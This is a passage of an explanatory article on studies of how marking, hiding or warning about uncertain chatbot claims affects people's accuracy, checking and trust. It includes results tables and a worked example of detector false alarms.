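None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, possibly because the unshaded words looked verified. Some people found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it visual noise.

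The diagram reduced how often people clicked on a link, to an estimated 32% of cases from 56% without scores, and they also searched the web less. They didn't agree with the chatbot more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the scores as a check in themselves.

The scores differed in how they were produced as well as in how much text they covered. The shading used word probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own statements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the method. The researchers didn't correct the scores for overconfidence because they wanted to test what current systems would show. Better scores might have improved people's accuracy.

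### Hiding the doubtful claims

If a system can identify its doubtful claims, it could remove them instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two options in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the claims were wrong on average. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about its subject was correct, and could open the subject's Wikipedia article to check.

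| Treatment of doubtful claims | Correct judgements | Opened the article | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Reliable claims highlighted instead | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People did worst when the doubtful claims were orange. They did significantly worse than the two groups who had the claims hidden from them, although the 12-point gap from the group who saw the unmarked version could be due to chance. This is surprising because human annotators supplied the labels and Do and Geyer treated them as correct, so rejecting every orange claim would have been a good strategy. People may have misunderstood the colour, or relied on it instead of opening the article, though the groups did not differ significantly in how often they opened it.

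The test favored hiding claims, because people couldn't accept a false statement that had been removed from the biography. They also didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, which suggests that readers don't notice when information is missing.

This makes mistaken removals more serious, and checkers such as VeriScore reject many supported claims. Readers can still check a true claim that the software has coloured orange, but they won't know to look for one it has deleted. The version with removals did at least use two dots in brackets to show where something was missing.

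Making a claim vague keeps some of its information. For example, Do and Geyer used a language model to change "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s", and then corrected the vague wording by hand. The new version is more likely to be true, but it is still false if the man never moved.

### When warnings make people reject right answers

Drawing attention to doubt can lead people to reject good answers as well as bad ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong.

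Some people saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. Others saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or an argument that left them to work out which answer it supported. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns, calculated from the other two, show how often people would decide correctly whether to follow advice that was right 50% or 90% of the time.

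| Shown with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions, advice 50% right | Right decisions, advice 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Argument without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but it also reduced how often they followed right advice by 14. At these rates, highlighting improves decisions only if the advice is right less than about 56% of the time. The 14-point fall could be due to chance. But in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted helpful advice, from 47% to 30%. Li and Aral similarly found that orange highlighting lowered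 trust, but they did not test whether the lower trust was warranted.

The reminder did best on the logic questions, although its wording was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It may have prompted people to think again without telling them what to conclude. On the bean task, it didn't significantly improve the balance between good and bad reliance, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings beside health answers lowered trust in AI, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it.

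No detector is perfect, so even readers who understand the warnings face a trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a detector flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A reader who rejects every flagged answer avoids eight errors but loses nine correct answers. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for trivia.

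The same detector becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. If the chatbot gets 98 questions right, the detector flags about ten right answers and fewer than two wrong ones, so about 86% of its warnings are false alarms. A developer could raise the threshold for a warning, but the detector would then miss more of the remaining errors.

Readers lose fewer correct answers if they treat a flag as a reason to check, because checking can show that a flagged answer is right. How well this works depends on how easily they can reach and understand the evidence. Xu and colleagues' underlines took people straight to the quoted passage, where a mismatch was easy to see. The medical questions in Villavicencio and colleagues' study were much harder to check. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the answers right.
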